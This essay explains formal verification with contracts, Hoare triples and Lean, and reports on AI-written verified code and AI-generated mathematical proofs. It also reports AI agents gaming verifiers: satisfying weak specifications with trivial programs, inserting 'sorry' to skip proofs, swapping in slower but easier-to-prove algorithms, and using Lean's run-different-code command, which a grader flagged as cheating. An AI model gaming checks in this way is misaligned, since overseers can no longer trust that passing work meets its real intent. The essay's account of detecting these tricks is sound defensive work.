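A contract can require behavior that an import rule can't, such as an error when a price function receives an unknown item. A verifier can then try to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input, including those that no test covers. If the proof succeeds, a reviewer can read the contract instead of the code. The reviewer still has to decide whether the contract requires the right behavior, which can be harder than it seems.

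### Hoare triples

Many verifiers build on a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

and means that if the precondition P is true when the code C starts, the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. For example, {x > 0} x := x + 1 {x > 1} is a correct triple. A program that never finishes satisfies every triple, so Dafny and Lean, two languages for writing verified programs, normally require a proof that the program finishes as well.

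A simple rule joins two pieces of code:

if {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}

Anyone who trusts the first two triples can derive the third without seeing the code of A or B.

Suppose a program has to report whether a number x is in a list. It sorts the list and then uses binary search, which repeatedly looks at the middle item and discards the half that can't contain x. The contracts are:

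| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | Nothing | The output is in order and has the same elements as the input |
| Search | The list it receives is in order | The answer is "yes" exactly when x is in that list |
| Whole program | Nothing | The answer is "yes" exactly when x is in the original list |

The proof for the whole program takes three steps:

1. The sorted list is in order, so the search module's assumption is true.
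2. The search module therefore answers "yes" exactly when x is in the sorted list.
3. The sorted list has the same elements as the original, so the answer is right for the original too.

None of these steps depends on how the sorting works, so a programmer who switches to a faster sorting method has to prove only that the new code meets the sort contract.

Lean applies the same principle to mathematics. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark for vericoding* that a theorem in Lean can depend on what other theorems state but not on how their proofs work. This is Parnas's information hiding applied to proofs, and it lets people divide the work. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares a mathematician to a program manager who sets a project's architecture while people around the world fill in the missing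 parts.

### A sorting contract that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the contract for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this contract, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A coding agent rewarded for passing the verifier could end up writing that function.

The contract must therefore also demand the same elements, and even that wording leaves a gap. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a function could return 1, 3, which contains the same numbers but has lost one of the 3s. A more exact contract has two conditions:

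- No item in the output is greater than the one after it.
- Every number occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

For a list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions. If the list contains products to be sorted by price, two products with the same price can still come out in either order.

In the search program, the weak sort contract would make the proof for the whole program fail, because step 3 needs the two lists to have the same elements. The programmer would then learn that the sort contract was missing something. The outermost contract gets no such check, because no other verified code relies on it, so someone who knows what the program is for has to notice any gap in it.

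### How often models can write verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and kept 10,868 after quality checks. They removed any existing code and proofs and asked language models to supply both. The models usually had five attempts at a task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

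Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean proofs need more explicit steps. But the Lean set included thousands of tasks that the other two lacked, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the language. On the narrower job of proving existing Dafny code correct, models' success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Most tasks involved a single function. One was to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The contract requires the output to be another such list whose value is the sum of the inputs. For 5 + 3, the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, and the obvious output is 0, 0, 0, 1. But 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 also has the value 8, so the contract allows useless zeros at the end. These do no harm unless another module requires the shortest form.

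Some specifications had worse gaps, which let trivial programs satisfy them. The researchers found a handful of such specifications when they inspected a sample that a language model had translated from one verification language to another. In each case, either the translation had lost a condition or the person who wrote the original had left one out.

Models also tried to bypass the proof. Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, so the benchmark rejects any answer that contains it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that another system, AxDafny, checks for missing postconditions, postconditions that are always true and commands that bypass the proof. These checks catch the crudest failures, but the condition "the output is in order" would pass all three because it is present, can be false and does not bypass the proof.

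### Programs with several modules

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep a whole program consistent, which tests on single functions can't show. The researchers converted 43 real projects into Lean, including distributed systems, blockchain protocols and widely used Python libraries. For each project, people approved the modules' interfaces and specifications in advance. The agent had 90 minutes to write the code behind the interfaces and prove that it met every specification. In a second version, the agent was given the code and wrote only the proofs.

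| Agent's model | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code. Its failures were concentrated in certain projects, where many specifications depended on a few general facts that the agent never found. If the failures had been scattered at random, the agent would have completed almost none of the projects, because each had 63 specifications on average.

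The hardest specifications to prove required an output to account for all the relevant inputs, as the second condition of the sort contract does. Agents failed to prove 47.1% of these. Merely referring to another module made a specification hardly any harder to prove, so the boundaries between modules were not the main difficulty.

The successful agents also divided up their own proofs, although nobody scored them on writing reusable parts. In 80 of the 82 completed runs, they wrote at least one intermediate theorem that they used for two or more specifications, and such helper theorems typically made up over 70% of the proof. The proofs were apparently hard enough that agents rarely finished without these theorems, which fits Simon's argument that complex things get built when partial successes can be kept.

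These are working verified programs written largely by AI, but most are small. The best agent typically wrote 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof. A reviewer can skip the proof, which leaves much less to read, but 63 specifications may take longer to read than 65 lines of code. The reviewer also gets a guarantee for every input and a list of requirements that stays the same if an agent later rewrites the code. The test did not cover such rewrites, and Ye and colleagues leave maintenance to future work.

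Ye and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. Alone, it would allow a function that deletes every other account before creating the new one, so Vero constrains each function with several specifications. They also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that two specifications contradicted each other, which exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Such proofs cannot reveal a missing requirement, so they had people review all the specifications.

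### The statements behind OpenAI's proofs

AI systems now also produce many mathematical proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

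In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program called the kernel has verified every step. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however long it is. Kernels can have faults, and the Xena post mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject every false proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that people can export a proof and check it with independent software.

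According to the Xena post, the first question is whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. If someone required n to be at least 3 and also less than 3, the theorem would be true because no such n exists. The empty list met the weak sort contract for a similar reason.

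Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had published the code as something that "goes with" each paper and had never claimed that it always covered the main result. Someone who knew only that a paper had checked code could easily have assumed that its main result had been checked.

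A formal statement can be hard to review even when it matches the intended theorem. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. By far the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

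The proof is better evidence that the definitions include every group they should than that they exclude all others. If the definitions had left out a group, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. If a definition was too broad, the theorem would claim less, and a proof could still succeed. A small library of definitions that people have checked would help more than another proof. Experts have checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in this way, but it still lacks many definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

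Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the Xena author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and Anthropic then released its own. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

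Apart from a less important factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

OpenAI's proof came with Lean code for a slightly weaker bound. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, accepting weaker bounds to make the argument easier to follow. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, described these events in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and recommended starting with O'Donnell's version. OpenAI also arranged for three specialists, including both people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study its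 proof. A month later, Cook reported another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The Lean proof was enough to establish that the hypothesis was false, but people learned more by studying how the algorithm works. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The checked theorem doesn't show this because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit. The same paper points out that the new methods also refute a related hypothesis, a consequence that neither company's paper had stated.

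The refutation also affected hundreds of earlier results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". The proofs are still valid, but their precondition is false, so the results no longer guarantee anything. As Fortnow notes, the problems may be hard anyway. Because the papers openly stated the hypothesis as an assumption, others could tell which results had lost their support.

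Researchers could also look for a replacement for ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose an older and weaker assumption, which they prove is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero. OpenAI's algorithm is slower than that, so it doesn't refute the assumption. They show that researchers can still derive hardness results in the usual way, but with weaker bounds. This is much like replacing a module when the other parts relied only on its interface.

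### Understanding a proof that a machine has checked

Another of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even very rough solutions to certain systems of equations. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the new proofs were yet understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and at first thought the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

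Moshkovitz complained, among other things, about a missing interface. The proof uses a component called a noise gadget, and a reader needs to know what it guarantees when an answer is right and when it is wrong. She had to ask the AI model Astra for these guarantees, which it assembled from claims all over the paper. The Lean kernel could check the proof without this summary, but a person who wanted to follow the argument one part at a time needed it.

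Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and other experts, again with help from AI. By the end of October she was giving talks on what she called her "mental map" of the proof, according to Aaronson's *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* (2026). She identified a new kind of code as the main innovation, along with two smaller ingredients that others might use elsewhere. OpenAI's model had apparently needed about three hours of computing per solved problem, on average, so the experts took far longer to understand the proof than the model took to find it.

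Human proofs can be just as hard to read. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. His advisor then asked him for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. Fortnow says he understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof of it. He also repeats a colleague's suggestion that readers can learn more from a badly written proof because they have to work out the details, but he doesn't accept that as an excuse for writing badly.

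Some researchers now verify and simplify AI-generated proofs before they publish them. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Their algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a goal that had gone unmet for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

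Companies differ in how they get their AI's proofs explained. OpenAI published its proofs and left mathematicians to make sense of them, while Anthropic gave one of its results to two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, and paid for the chance to have them write it up first. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both, because the first sets off a race to do work that may bring little credit and the second lets a company choose who explains its discoveries. Axiom also has mathematicians add an academic explanation to its Lean proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

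An engineer may not need this kind of understanding. Someone who only wants to use a sorting function can rely on its contract, just as a mathematician can use a theorem without reading its proof. But someone adapting the method to a new problem needs to know which ideas make it work. AI may do more of that adapting too, and Aaronson acknowledges that some people will be happy to leave both jobs to it.

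### Running time and other omissions

The sort contract doesn't cover speed. Contracts often leave this out, and in Lean the omission is hard to avoid. Lean treats two functions as equal if they return the same output for every input, so a specification that is only a condition on the function holds for a slow sort whenever it holds for a fast one.

Vero's specifications are of this kind, and some agents took advantage of the freedom. In five cases, agents replaced algorithms that were hard to verify with simpler, less efficient ones. They proved all 250 of the relevant specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The replacements met every stated requirement, but an engineer who needed the original speed would have to reject them.

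To specify running time, someone has to describe the computation's individual steps. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a proof in which one step combines strings of bits using two simple operations. Anyone in the field can see that this step takes a reasonable amount of time, and he didn't mention the point when he presented the proof in a 2025 post, but proving it formally is very complicated. Such proofs may quickly become easier, since OpenAI has already released Lean code for a much harder result about how much memory computations need.

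A function's running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a function compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. It meets the contract "return yes exactly when the two match", but an attacker who can time it can find the letters one by one, with at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. Simon's thief opened the faulty safe in the same way. To protect the password, the contract would also have to require the same running time for every guess of that length.

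### Differences between the model and the machine

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, and the program that runs may differ from that model. Lean has a command that makes the computer run different code from that in the proof. Programmers use it to substitute a faster version, but an agent could use it to prove a theorem about one function and run another. Vero's grader checks for this. It also rejects new unproved assumptions, and it copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project. The grader rejected the best agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to complete.

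Even without any trick, the guarantee depends on the compiler and the processor. If the compiler translates the sort function incorrectly, the proof remains valid but the list comes out wrong. Engineers can also verify the compiler and the processor's design. The remaining assumptions are then about the physical chip, and someone has to test them by measurement across the temperatures and voltages at which the chip will run. Thompson's circuit, for example, relied on stray physical effects that reasoning from a logic diagram alone would have missed.
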